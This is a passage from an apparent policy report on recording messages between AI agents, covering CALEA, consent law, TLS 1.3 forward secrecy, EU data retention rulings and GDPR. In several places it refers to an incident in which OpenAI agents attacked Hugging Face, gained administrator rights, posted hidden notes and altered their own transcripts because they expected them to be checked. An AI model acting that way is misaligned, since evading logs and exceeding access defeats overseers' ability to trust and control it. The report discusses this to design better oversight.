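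The FCC also argued that the duty was too vague to help carriers decide which weaknesses to fix first. It preferred the improvements that carriers had agreed to make voluntarily, such as faster repairs and tighter access controls. The carriers' associations, which had asked for the reversal, welcomed it in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025). Gomez disagreed, arguing in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the Salt Typhoon attack showed how few incentives companies have to fix such weaknesses.

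CALEA requires carriers to build a sensitive system. On the FCC's reading, which may well be correct, it requires little protection for the rest of the network, through which hackers reached that system in at least two cases. The law also does not protect the stored call records that made up most of what Salt Typhoon stole. Lawmakers who require agent traffic to be recorded could avoid these gaps by putting the security requirements in the same law.

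Congress had not closed the gap by September 2026. That month, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill for voluntary security practices and an optional certificate, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. The bill would impose no binding standard on carriers.

### Whether consent rules protect people whose agents are recorded

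CALEA concerns recording by the government. Private recording falls under other laws, which depend mainly on consent. The federal Wiretap Act allows a person to record a conversation if they take part in it or if one participant agrees, unless they record it to commit a crime or another legal wrong. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. It also restricts outsiders from reading messages in transit without everyone's consent.

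Neither rule gives much protection to a traveller whose agent deals with an airline's agent. The airline is a party to the exchange, so federal law lets it record whatever it receives. As the FCC noted, the federal definition of interception covers only messages in transit, so copying a message from the airline's server after it arrives wouldn't count as interception. California's stricter rule helps mainly with spoken conversations. People who send written messages usually expect the recipient to have a copy, so it is hard to argue that keeping one is secret recording.

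| What happens | Federal law | California law |
|---|---|---|
| The airline keeps the written fare request it received | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| An outside company reads the messages in transit for the airline | Usually allowed if the airline agrees | May need everyone's consent |
| The airline records a phone call from the traveller's voice agent | Allowed | Unclear who must consent, and whether the agent can do so |

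The middle row matters most for AI tools, and judges have begun to rule on such cases. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to several companies' customer service lines sued Google because its AI had listened to the calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to the staff. Google argued that it was only a tool of those companies, like a tape recorder. In February 2025, a federal judge in California let the case proceed. The judge held that Google could count as an outsider because it was able to use the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its models, even if it had not done so.

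In August 2025, another federal judge in California took a similar approach in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a case about an AI assistant that took telephone orders for a pizza chain. Both were early rulings that decided only that the claims could go ahead, and both concerned human callers. If a person's voice agent had placed the pizza order, the court would first have had to decide whether the agent's words were the person's own communication.

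These cases could complicate the use of a second writer. A gateway company or model provider that copies agent traffic may need everyone's consent in California if it can also use the copies for itself. A contract forbidding other uses might not be enough, since the judge in *Ambriz* considered what Google was able to do. A second writer would be safer if it kept only fingerprints or encrypted copies it couldn't read. A law requiring the recording could also settle the matter.

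### The ability to record one target and the habit of recording everyone

Salt Typhoon stole call records on a large scale but obtained the content of calls and texts for only a limited number of people. This is most likely because carriers store call records for all their customers but do not normally record the calls themselves. To hear a conversation, the hackers had to pick a target and listen while the person was talking. If the carriers had recorded every call and kept the recordings, the same break-in could have exposed years of conversations, including those of people the hackers had not thought to target.

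A complete archive of agent traffic would store content the way carriers store call records. Investigators need a judge's approval before a carrier copies anything for a wiretap, but the archive would already hold the copies before anyone had to justify access. Protection would then depend on whoever controls the archive, and a dishonest employee or a hacker with stolen credentials could skip the legal process.

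But targeted recording starts only when someone is suspicious, so a wiretap can't recover earlier calls. Before July 2026, nobody at OpenAI had reason to expect an attack on Hugging Face, and METR could reconstruct it only because OpenAI's systems had saved the agents' transcripts anyway. If OpenAI had started recording only after the June 27 alert, it would have captured the July messages but not the notes from May.

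A company could record its riskiest agents all the time and others only after an alert. It would then need a separate list of who authorised each recording, a check that Vodafone never bought, and would have to keep that list where an intruder in the recording system couldn't change it.

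## The dispute over reading encrypted traffic inside companies

Between 2016 and 2018, banks and internet engineers argued over a new version of the encryption that protects web connections. Under the old version, a company could decrypt recordings of its own internal traffic with one stored key. The new version made this impossible, and the IETF, which maintains the standard, did not agree to an exception. Companies have since found other ways to read their traffic, and they could use these methods to record messages between AI agents.

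### Two IETF policies on monitoring

The IETF had debated wiretapping earlier, after some of its engineers working on an internet telephony standard asked whether to add an interception feature like those in ordinary telephone equipment. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list on the question. At a meeting in Washington, many spoke against the feature and very few spoke strongly for it, though a sizeable part of the audience abstained in a show of hands.

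In May 2000 the IETF (2000) announced in *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (RFC 2804) that it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. It took no position on whether wiretapping is moral. It argued that an international body was the wrong place to implement national laws, which vary widely. It also argued that even an unused interception feature makes a system more complex, and therefore more likely to contain security flaws. The Greek phone-tapping case supported the second argument four years later.

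The IETF's definition of wiretapping covers only cases where a third party receives the information and neither the sender nor the recipient knows. An airline that keeps a fare request it received is not wiretapping in this sense, and neither is a company that logs its own agents.

The second policy, RFC 7258, followed a year of disclosures about mass surveillance (Robachevsky, 2014, *IETF Issues RFC 7258 Declaring That Pervasive Monitoring Is An Attack*). *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) recorded the IETF's consensus that indiscriminate, very large-scale collection of content or metadata is an attack, and that new standards should make it harder. It defined an attack as anything that defeats the intentions of the people communicating without their agreement. The motive doesn't matter, because a protocol can't let in a well-meaning monitor and keep out a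 criminal using the same technique.

Farrell and Tschofenig accepted that some monitoring is useful. Spam filters, for example, have to read mail. Farrell and Tschofenig also wrote that it was not acceptable to make networks unmanageable for the sake of privacy. A company that openly checks its own agents probably falls within this exception. A law ordering internet carriers to copy all agent traffic would be much closer to what the IETF calls an attack.

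### How forward secrecy works

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". It normally protects the MCP or A2A messages that agents from two companies exchange over the web. Before 2018, many companies used a version of TLS that worked as follows, with the travel company as the client and the airline as the server.

1. The travel company's software invented a random secret, encrypted it with the airline's public key and sent it.
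2. The airline's server decrypted the secret with its private key, which it might use for years.
3. Both sides used the secret to produce the keys for that session.

Anyone who recorded the traffic and later obtained the airline's private key could decrypt the secret and use it to decrypt the whole conversation. The same key could decrypt every other session that had relied on it.

TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in August 2018, removed this method (Stanger, 2026). Instead, each side generates a temporary secret for each session. An example with small numbers shows how the two sides can agree on a key without sending it. Both start with the numbers 5 and 23, which anyone may know.

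1. The travel company picks the secret number 3. It divides 5³ by 23 and sends the remainder, 10.
2. The airline picks the secret number 7. It divides 5⁷ by 23 and sends the remainder, 17.
3. The travel company divides 17³ by 23, and the airline divides 10⁷ by 23. Both get the remainder 14, from which they produce the session's keys.

An eavesdropper sees 10 and 17 but not 3, 7 or 14. It's easy to work backwards from numbers this small, but real connections use numbers too large for any existing computer to do this. The airline still has a long-lived private key, but uses it only to prove its identity. After the session, both sides delete their temporary secrets and the session's keys, so a thief who breaks into the airline's server a year later can't decrypt an old recording. This property is called forward secrecy.

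### The banks' objection

Banks said they needed to decrypt their own internal traffic to comply with regulations and find faults. Large companies typically copied traffic at a few points in their data centres and gave monitoring devices the servers' private keys to decrypt it. Those keys would no longer work for traffic encrypted with TLS 1.3.

NIST's *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3* (2024), a draft guide from the US standards institute, presents the companies' case at length. Staff of JPMorgan Chase and U.S. Bank contributed to the guide. A server that an attacker controls may not report the attack, but a copy of its network traffic can reveal it. Some devices keep poor logs, and companies sometimes have to reduce logging because it slows a machine down. A fault can also lie in a device between two servers, where neither server's log shows it.

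The alternatives were expensive. According to NIST, relying on the servers' own logs would require a separate system to collect and search terabytes of data. A company could instead place a proxy, a program that decrypts and re-encrypts traffic, between each pair of systems, but every proxy adds cost, delay and another point of failure.

One proposal at the IETF would have let servers reuse their temporary secrets. In the example, the airline would pick 7 once, keep using it and give a copy to its monitoring device. The device would capture the travel company's 10 from the network and calculate 14. The travel company would pick a new number each time, so the session keys would still differ, but anyone with the airline's 7 could calculate all of them.

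Opponents objected that this brought back the weakness TLS 1.3 was supposed to remove. *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management* (Williams, 2018) quotes a mailing-list message in which Tony Arcieri pointed out that a monitoring device with the reusable key could not only read traffic but also resume sessions it had decrypted and impersonate the clients. If the clients were agents, the device could send a payment request in the travel company's name.

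The proposal failed. Another participant in the discussion wrote in *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management* that the IETF had considered the idea for more than a year and found no consensus even to start work on it.

### The European variant

ETSI, a European standards body, published its own version in October 2018 under the name "enterprise TLS". ETSI (2018) says it was meant to help industry check compliance, find faults and detect attacks. The text quoted by Belyavsky (2018) lists only two differences from a normal TLS 1.3 key exchange: the server reuses its secret, and its certificate, the file that proves its identity, contains a notice of this reuse.

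The IETF wrote to ETSI with "serious concerns", mainly about the name, which implied that the variant was a form of TLS. It had made a similar complaint about an earlier ETSI project in 2017. By March 2019, ETSI was calling the variant Enterprise Transport Security.

Critics also doubted that the notice would protect anyone. Gillmor (2018), in *TLS clients should reject static Diffie-Hellman*, argued that the variant let a server weaken the encryption without the client's agreement, and proposed that client software refuse such connections. But ETSI's text allowed servers to omit the notice in "some essential circumstances". Popov (2018) predicted that if clients began refusing connections, some operators would treat the refusals as such a circumstance and omit the notice. Gillmor's proposal expired in 2019 without becoming a standard.

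ETSI has since updated the idea to resist quantum computers, which could one day break the key exchange in the example above. In *Quantum-Safe Enterprise Transport Security (QSETS)*, published in June 2026, the server keeps a long-lived secret called a seed. The server combines the seed with values that both sides send openly at the start of a session, and a monitoring device with a copy of the seed can repeat the calculation. ETSI says this "intentionally sacrifices" forward secrecy, and that anyone who steals the seed can read all the sessions it protected.

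The new version normally requires a notice in the certificate, but a client that doesn't look for the notice will connect as usual. Servers can omit the notice only if the client's operator already knows about the monitoring, for example from a company's network rules. ETSI also restricts the method to use inside a company's network. If the airline used it, the travel company's connection would have ordinary TLS 1.3 protection up to the edge of the airline's network, and the airline could monitor the message from there.

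The IETF was probably right to keep reusable secrets out of the general standard. A bank may have good reasons to read its own traffic, but any server on the internet could have used the same feature, and most customers would never have noticed. But the banks had a real problem, and the IETF's refusal left them to solve it elsewhere.

### NIST's guidance

NIST worked on the problem with banks and technology companies and published its final guide, SP 1800-37, in September 2025 (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2025). The guide demonstrates several ways for companies to read their traffic without changing the TLS 1.3 standard. In one, which is close to the proposal that failed at the IETF, servers reuse their secrets, but only for a limited time. Alternatively, each server can send a copy of every session's keys to a central store, or the company can route traffic through a device that decrypts,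 inspects and re-encrypts it.

In *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, an earlier draft of the summary, Souppaya, Polk and colleagues (2024) restricted the methods to a single company's data centres, excluded connections between a company and its customers over the public internet, and wanted users to know about the monitoring. Companies should keep recorded traffic encrypted and delete it once they no longer need it.

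Souppaya and colleagues also thought decryption more suitable for systems that guard sensitive data and communicate with a small, predictable set of machines. They saw less benefit and more risk on networks with many changing users and destinations, and did not recommend decrypting everything. Companies can still check metadata on those changing networks for anomalies. Many agents produce similar traffic, because they choose new tools and partners as they work. A payment agent that always contacts the same two banks would be a better candidate for full decryption.

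Some engineers still did not want companies to intercept the connection. Responding to the 2024 draft, Preuß Mattsson (2024) argued on the IETF's TLS mailing list that any monitoring should happen inside the endpoints. He added that the telecoms industry had begun discussing a standard for "virtual taps" inside endpoints.

### Three places to record agents' messages

The travel company could record the Lisbon booking's fare request in its harness, at a gateway both companies trust, or on the network using stored keys.

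| Recording point | Who can read the message | What a thief gains | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Travel company and airline, each from its own copy | The logs of the company the thief broke into | Whatever the harness fails to log or falsifies |
| Trusted gateway | Both companies and the gateway's operator | All traffic passing through during the break-in, plus any stored copies | Traffic that goes around the gateway, such as a subtask that the harness passes directly to a helper |
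| Network with stored keys | Anyone with both the recording and the right keys | Every recorded session that the stolen keys unlock | Messages that never cross the network, and sessions whose keys are missing |

Endpoint recording leaves forward secrecy intact, because nobody has to keep the connection's keys. The log still needs protection, since it contains the text the encryption hid. The main drawback is that the record depends on the endpoint. NIST's *Risk and Compliance Management*, part of the guide's web version, warns that skilled attackers often begin by changing, disabling or avoiding the security software on a machine. The agents that altered their own transcripts at OpenAI did something similar.

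A gateway is harder for an agent to tamper with if the agent can't reach the gateway's controls. The connections on both sides of the gateway can have forward secrecy. If they do, and the gateway checks messages without storing them, a thief who breaks in can't read earlier traffic. But during the break-in, the thief could read and change messages, for example by raising the price limit in the fare request.

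Stored keys are most useful when a company needs to review past internal traffic. In July 2026, a recorder between OpenAI's sandboxes and Artifactory could have copied the notes that background programs posted, which the transcripts missed. If the connection was encrypted, OpenAI would also have needed the keys. But the agents gained administrator rights over the machines that ran Artifactory. If those machines had held a reusable secret, the agents might have stolen it. With access to the recordings, they might then have read other users' traffic too, though forward secrecy would have limited the damage.

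A long retention period makes this risk worse. Souppaya and colleagues point out that recorded traffic stays at risk until the company destroys the matching keys. If the company used such recordings to meet the AI Act's six-month minimum, it would have to keep the keys for six months too, giving up forward secrecy for that long. It could instead decrypt the traffic at once and encrypt the resulting log with a different key, but anyone who stole the log and its key could read all of it.

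The travel company could reduce the danger by keeping the encrypted recording itself and having an outside firm keep the session keys. A thief would then have to break into both companies, and an auditor would need both to cooperate.

Decrypted recordings can also be falsified, which weakens them as evidence. NIST warns that anyone with a session's keys can read its traffic, change it and insert new messages. A dishonest company could therefore alter its recording and encrypt the false version with the genuine keys. To prevent this, the recorder should give an outsider a fingerprint of the encrypted traffic before anyone at the company can combine the recording with the keys. The recording would still prove only what crossed the network.

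For most exchanges between companies, endpoint logs on both sides are the better choice. They don't require weakening TLS, and each company can check the other's copy. A gateway is worth adding for agents that handle money or sensitive data, because it can block messages as well as record them. Stored keys make sense mainly inside a data centre, for a short period and for a few high-risk systems.

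### Personal agents and end-to-end encryption

If the traveller runs an agent on her own laptop, using a model she has downloaded, her internet provider can record only metadata, and the traffic doesn't pass through an employer's gateway. She can keep a log, but she can also edit or delete it. The airline and the payment company still have their own copies of what her agent sent them, which would usually be enough to settle a dispute about the fare.

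The hardest case is an exchange in which both ends are private. Two friends' agents might arrange a dinner through a messaging service with end-to-end encryption, which CALEA doesn't require carriers to undo. In its 2000 policy, the IETF wrote that it could see no engineering solution for tapping traffic that the devices at each end adequately protect. There is still no solution for recording such traffic on the network.

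A law could get around this by requiring the messaging app to send a copy of each message, or its key, to a recorder. According to the IETF, an encrypted conference call with a secret wiretap function has to hide who else is receiving the keys, so participants can't check that the call is private, even when nobody is listening. An openly announced recorder would be more honest, but its archive of private messages would still be a target for thieves.

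Such a law would also miss the people investigators most want to record. Because the law would be public, they could learn about the recorder and switch to software without it, or encrypt their messages before giving them to the app. The IETF made the same point about wiretaps in general, which work best against people who don't expect them or think they have done nothing wrong.

Agents can weaken the privacy that end-to-end encryption provides, even without a recording law. If the traveller's agent uses a model in the cloud to answer a friend's message, the harness has to send the friend's words to the model provider. This third company can then read the message, even though the encryption worked as intended. If the law made model providers keep all agent traffic, the provider would have to store the words of a friend who may never have used an agent or agreed to any recording. Running the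 model on the traveller's device would avoid this, but then no outsider would have a second record.

A recording law could reasonably exempt private exchanges between people's own agents and rely on businesses' records when an agent buys something or signs a contract. Investigators would lose some evidence, for example when two private agents plan a fraud together. They could still seize the users' devices with a court order, but would find the messages only if the agents or their users had kept them.

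## European data retention and the courts' limits on it

From 2006 to 2014, a European Union directive required telephone and internet companies to keep metadata about all their customers for at least six months, in case the police needed it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck it down because it covered everyone, including people with no connection to crime. The Court has since allowed some general retention under strict conditions. A law requiring companies to record all agent traffic would face the same objection, which would be stronger if the records included content.

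### What companies had to keep

The EU's Data Retention Directive required companies to keep data on every customer's communications in advance, whereas CALEA only requires American carriers to be able to tap a chosen customer. According to Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework*, companies had to keep the data needed to determine the source, destination, date, time, duration and type of a communication, as well as the device used and the location of mobile equipment. Each member state chose a retention period between six months and two years.

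A record might show that someone near Cologne's main station called a heart clinic at 9:10 and talked for four minutes, but it would not include anything said on the call.

### How useful the data was, and what it cost

The Commission evaluated the directive in 2011. Figures from member states at the time suggested that about 90% of the data police requested was six months old or less when they first asked for it, and about 70% was three months old or less (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026, *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a briefing for the European Parliament). These figures weaken the case for keeping data for two years, but they don't show whether the data helped solve any crimes.

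Critics, including regulators, complained about the lack of evidence as early as 2005, before the directive existed. In 2011 the Commission acknowledged a continuing perception that there was little evidence of the data's value, either by itself or compared with other methods of investigation. A 2020 study for the Commission did not supply that evidence. Law enforcement agencies could not say in how many cases metadata had been decisive, though some interviews suggested it had helped indirectly.

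The first academic study of the effect of data retention on crime appeared in 2026 and covered 11 member states from 2000 to 2019. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that it found a significant fall in crime, but only a year or more after countries introduced retention. Crime seemed to fall because people felt watched, rather than because police made more arrests. Much else changed in those countries over two decades, so a single study can't settle the question. Deterrence may also work differently on agents. Some agents in the OpenAI incident expected their transcripts to be checked and altered them in response.

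Public evidence on cost is also limited, and some of it comes from the companies that would have to pay. The German internet industry association eco estimates that a planned German retention law would cost companies hundreds of millions of euros. It points out that they would get no compensation if a court later suspended the law, as has happened in Germany before. If legislators require agent logs but ignore the Court's limits, companies could similarly lose money on systems they then have to switch off.

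### What the Court struck down in 2014 and 2016

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that metadata could help. It also found that the directive did not violate the essence of the right to privacy, because it did not cover the content of communications. But metadata, taken together, can reveal where people live, how they spend their days and whom they meet.

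The Court declared the whole directive invalid, mainly because it made no distinctions. It applied even to people under no suspicion, and to doctors and lawyers with a duty of secrecy. It didn't require a court or independent body to approve access, and it gave no criteria for setting the retention period between six months and two years. Its security rules were too weak, and it didn't require companies to keep the data inside the EU.

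National retention laws remained in force, and companies and citizens challenged them. In *Tele2/Watson* (2016), a case about Swedish and British laws, the Court ruled that member states could not require general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime. They could require targeted retention for serious crime, for example in a particular area or for a group of people, if objective evidence justified the choice. The police would normally need prior approval from a court or independent body to see the data, and would have to notify the people concerned once doing so could no longer harm the investigation.

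### What the Court later allowed

Governments argued that they could not know in advance whose data they would need. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about French and Belgian laws, the Court kept its general ban but set out several exceptions. It added another in 2024, in a second case with the same name (C-470/21).

| Purpose | What a member state may require |
|---|---|
| Protecting national security against a serious threat that is real and present or foreseeable | General retention of traffic and location data for a limited time, subject to review by a court or independent body |
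| Fighting serious crime | Targeted retention of traffic and location data; general retention, for a limited time, of the IP addresses from which people connect |
| Fighting any crime | Retention of subscribers' identities; since 2024, also of IP addresses, if strict separation prevents conclusions about private lives |

The 2024 case concerned a French agency that used IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, to find the names of people suspected of sharing films and music illegally. The Court had earlier treated the general retention of these addresses as a serious intrusion, because someone could combine them with other data to trace what a person did online. It now held that the intrusion was less serious if the law required a "watertight" separation between categories of retained data, so that nobody could draw precise conclusions about a person's private life.

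Some lawyers see the ruling as a change of direction, while others think it applies only to one unusual scheme. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, holds that the ruling's reasoning can't justify general retention of more revealing traffic and location data (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026, *Towards new EU data retention rules*).

In September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court, proposed extending the 2024 reasoning to all traffic and location data, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). This would allow general retention for more purposes, if the separation held for the whole retention period and the law required no more than was strictly necessary. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who had not yet ruled when the Court published it.

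Szpunar nevertheless thought that the Belgian law in the case should fail, because it required no real separation and sometimes let companies decide which data they needed to retain and for how long. That second criticism could also apply to the AI Act, which lets providers choose which events to record. A duty to record all agents would need much clearer limits.

Exceptions can also expand. France has relied on a continuing threat to national security to justify general retention. One scholar quoted by Mildebrath and González Vidal argues that France has turned the exception into the rule, but French courts have accepted the practice.

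### Plans for a new European law

The EU has had no common retention law since 2014. Italy requires companies to keep some data for up to six years to investigate terrorism and organised crime, while Austria and Slovenia have no general retention duty. Police complain that data is deleted before they can ask for it, and companies object to following different rules in each country.

The Commission planned to finish an assessment of a new law in the first quarter of 2026 and possibly to present a proposal by the end of June. By July it had published neither. The law's prospects had become less certain, which González Vidal and Mildebrath attributed to the reservations of at least one influential member state. Justice ministers again supported retention that month (Agence Europe, 2026). There still appeared to be no proposal in early December.

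Most member states want data kept for around a year, and for at least six months. Many also want to include messaging services, which the 2006 directive largely did not cover. According to heise online's *Data Retention*, some governments defend untargeted storage of location data because it can help find missing people. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposes a new law because it argues that the police can already obtain the large amount of data that companies keep for their own purposes.

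Germany is moving ahead on its own with a government bill that would make internet providers store IP addresses for three months, along with certain port numbers, which help distinguish customers who share an address. Piratenpartei Deutschland's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026) was still urging parliament to reject the bill on November 16. A day later, *OpenChaos am 03. Dezember* (ike, 2026), an announcement by the Cologne branch of the hacker association Chaos Computer Club, described the bill as close to adoption.

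None of these plans would require companies to record what agents send each other. The records could show that a company's server had connected to the internet, but not the fare request it sent.

### Data protection rules for agent logs

A company that logs its own agents has to follow a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whenever a log entry relates to an identifiable person.

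- The company needs a legal basis for keeping the data, such as consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. Health data needs an additional justification from a shorter list.
- Under data minimisation, the company may keep only what its purpose requires. NAVEX's *ICO report agentic AI opportunities and risks* quotes the British version of the rule, under which data must be "adequate, relevant, and limited to what is necessary".
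- Under storage limitation, the company must delete the data, or make it anonymous, once the purpose no longer requires it.
- People can ask for a copy of their data.
- They can also ask the company to erase it, though the company may refuse if a law requires the data or it needs the data for a legal claim.

These rules don't always favour smaller logs. *Agentic AI*, advice from the British law firm Prettys, warns that exchanges between agents can hide what happened to a person's data, and recommends audit trails that a company can use to answer requests for access. Without a log, the company might not be able to tell a customer which other companies had received her details.

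On October 21, 2026, EU governments agreed their position on a package of amendments to the GDPR that would make it easier to train AI on personal data (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Turki (2026), in *Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken sein*, reports that a study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. If employees found it harder to get copies of their data, they would also find it harder to learn what an employer's agents had recorded about them.

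### A medical appointment in an agent's log

Suppose Anna asks a booking company's agent to find her an appointment at a breast clinic. She writes that she has found a lump, that her sister Clara had breast cancer at 38, and that Clara can drive her any day after three. The agent passes this on to the clinic's agent, which offers a slot at 3:30 on Thursday.

| What the log could contain | Whose data it is | Why an auditor might need it |
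|---|---|---|
| The time of the request and the clinic's name | Anna's | To confirm that the request arrived |
| The lump | Anna's health data | To check that the agent passed on how urgent the case was |
| Clara's cancer | Clara's health data, and relevant to Anna's risk | To check that the agent passed on the family history |
| When Clara can drive | Clara's | Hardly at all after the appointment |

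The booking company can use Anna's details to make the appointment because she asked for it, and it can ask for her explicit consent to use her health data. Keeping the messages afterwards to audit the agent is a separate purpose. A legitimate interest in checking its software might be enough for ordinary data, but under the GDPR it isn't enough for health data. The company would probably need Anna's explicit consent to the log as well, unless it needed the messages for a legal claim.

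Clara is the harder case because she hasn't used the agent, may not know it exists, and can't consent to a log she doesn't know about. Anna can't consent for her. The clinic has a stronger justification than the booking company for keeping the family history, because it needs the information to treat Anna and its staff have a duty of secrecy. The booking company only needed to deliver the message.

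A recording law could provide the missing justification, since the GDPR allows laws to authorise the use of health data for reasons of substantial public interest. Such a law must be proportionate and protect the people concerned. Legislators would then have to explain why they needed to keep everyone's data, as the Court asked about the 2006 directive.

Under data minimisation, the company could delete Clara's driving times soon after the visit. The medical details are more difficult. Suppose the agent left out the family history, so the clinic offered a slot six weeks later. The clinic's copy would show what it received, but only the booking company's log would show what Anna had told the agent. The company therefore has a good reason to keep her wording, perhaps until she has had time to complain, but not for years.

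Anna can ask for a copy of the log. Clara has the same right to her own data, but if Anna wrote only "my sister", the company may be unable to tell that the entry is about Clara. The GDPR doesn't require it to collect more information just to identify her. If it does identify her, it has to avoid revealing Anna's symptoms in the copy it gives her. If the law required companies to keep full logs for a fixed period, neither sister could have the entry erased before the period ended.

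### The UK regulator's questions about agents

The UK kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces it, published an early report on agents in January 2026. The report was not formal guidance, but in it the ICO emphasised that the law still applies in full to the growing amount of personal data that agents process, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*.

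In October the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on how organisations manage the data protection risks of agents. It invited developers, companies using agents, and security and privacy experts to respond by November 20 (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). The answers will inform guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

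The ICO had already questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of agents. It referred to reports of incidents such as the one involving Hugging Face. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

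A company can hardly protect personal data if it doesn't know where its agents send it, so the ICO has reason to want better records. But the ICO also has to stop companies from keeping more data than they need. The guidance would be most useful if it told companies when to log the wording of an agent's messages, because the GDPR's general principles don't specify this.

### How far the comparison with phone metadata holds

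A log of agent traffic can be much more intrusive than the records required by the 2006 directive, which the Court struck down. Under the directive, the police could have learned that Anna had called a breast clinic. Her agent's log also mentions the lump and her sister's diagnosis. In 2014 the Court found that the directive had left the essence of privacy intact because it did not cover the content of communications. The state could not make that argument for a law requiring full transcripts from everyone.

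The separation that the Court accepted in 2024 would also be harder to achieve with messages like Anna's. A provider can keep IP addresses in one database and names in another, whereas Anna's message contains her name, her symptoms and her sister's illness in the same few sentences. Software could try to remove the names, but "my sister, who had cancer at 38" may still identify Clara to anyone who knows the family.

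Many agent exchanges concern no person, whereas phone records almost always do. An agent that checks the price of printer paper or requests a weather forecast from a server produces no data that the GDPR protects, unless the log links the request to someone. Legislators could therefore allow longer retention for traffic between machines, though companies can't always tell in advance which messages will contain personal details. In comments published by the Council of the EU, member states noted a similar problem with data covered by professional secrecy, which a provider can't recognise when storing it.

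The Court's retention rulings also concern laws that require communications companies to store their customers' data for the authorities. An airline that keeps the fare requests it receives is recording its own dealings, as shops and banks have long done. The GDPR limits what the airline can keep, but the ban on general retention doesn't apply to it. This distinction would become much weaker if a law required every company to keep every agent exchange and let the police search the records. Each company would still hold records of only its own dealings, but together those records would cover almost everyone.

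Searching the logs could also conflict with the Court's rulings. In 2020 the Court ruled that a state may order automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only to protect national security. The analysis must be temporary and open to review by a court or independent body. It must use fixed criteria instead of a model that keeps learning, and a person must check every match. Authorities would need AI to search the logs of millions of companies, because nobody could do it by hand. A law ordering companies to have AI search all agent traffic for ordinary crimes would probably fail the Court's test. A company that checks its own agents for faults, without a state order, is a different case.

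### Narrower ways to keep a record

Legislators could reduce the intrusion by requiring less data, shorter retention or better protection. Each of these designs would work differently for Anna's booking.

| Design | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | That the agent contacted the clinic, and when | It can't show that the agent left out the family history, and the clinic's name still suggests an illness |
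| Full text for a short period | Exactly what the agent sent | A patient may discover the harm after the text is gone |
| Encrypted text with split keys | The same, if both key holders cooperate | Two organisations have to protect the system, and they could collude |
| Preservation on request | Whatever still exists when the order arrives | Companies may already have deleted the evidence |

Metadata suits routine exchanges and would have been enough for some investigations, but it would not have helped much with the OpenAI agents, whose notes looked like ordinary requests to a package store.

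The right period depends on how quickly people discover problems. In the OpenAI case, 69 days passed between the first known note and the day the company connected its agents to the attack. Under a 30-day limit, the note would have been deleted by then, while a 90-day limit would have left OpenAI 21 days to stop the deletion. The age of the phone data that police requested under the directive also suggests a limit of around 90 days. Police argue for longer periods for fraud, cybercrime and child abuse, which are often discovered late. A rejected job applicant may also need more than three months.

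With split keys, the booking company would store the encrypted messages and an independent organisation would hold a separate key for each booking. This would limit what an auditor can read and make erasure easier. If the key holder destroyed the key to Anna's booking, nobody could read the messages, but the encrypted entry could stay in place and a hash chain computed from the encrypted text would still verify. The metadata would have to be deleted separately. Split keys come closer than a plain archive to the separation the Court required in 2024, although the Court has never ruled on such a design for message content.

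Preservation on request, often called quick freeze, is the least intrusive option because it begins with a particular incident or suspicion. Preservation periods vary widely in Europe. Slovenia allows 30 days, extendable once to 60, while Ireland allows 90 days, or 72 hours in its emergency version. Since August 18, 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has also let authorities in one member state order a service provider operating in another to preserve or hand over data.

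Governments object that an order to freeze data can't recover what a company has already deleted. The objection is strong for phone companies that delete metadata as soon as they no longer need it for billing. It may be weaker for companies that run agents, since they often keep logs for a while to find faults. But some records may be gone before an order arrives. A2A's default task store, for example, loses its contents when it restarts.

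A combination would probably work best. Companies could keep metadata for six months and encrypted text for about 90 days, but only for agents that handle money, health or other sensitive matters. After a complaint or security alert, they would have to keep the relevant entries longer. For Anna's booking, the company would delete the messages after 90 days unless she or the clinic reported a problem. The law would also have to limit the scope of preservation orders. A broad order can extend a short retention period indefinitely for millions of people, as a US court's 2025 order on ChatGPT conversations showed.

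## The 2025 court order to keep ChatGPT conversations

From May to September 2025, a US court order made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to erase. The New York Times and other newspapers wanted them as evidence in a copyright lawsuit. The order was close to a test of keeping everything on a large AI service, though it exempted many business customers. The court later made OpenAI give the newspapers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

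### Why the newspapers wanted deleted chats

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations, including the Daily News and the Chicago Tribune, have since joined the lawsuit (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The newspapers accuse the companies of copying millions of articles to train their models. They also say that ChatGPT reproduces the articles in its answers, and its logs could show how often this happens.

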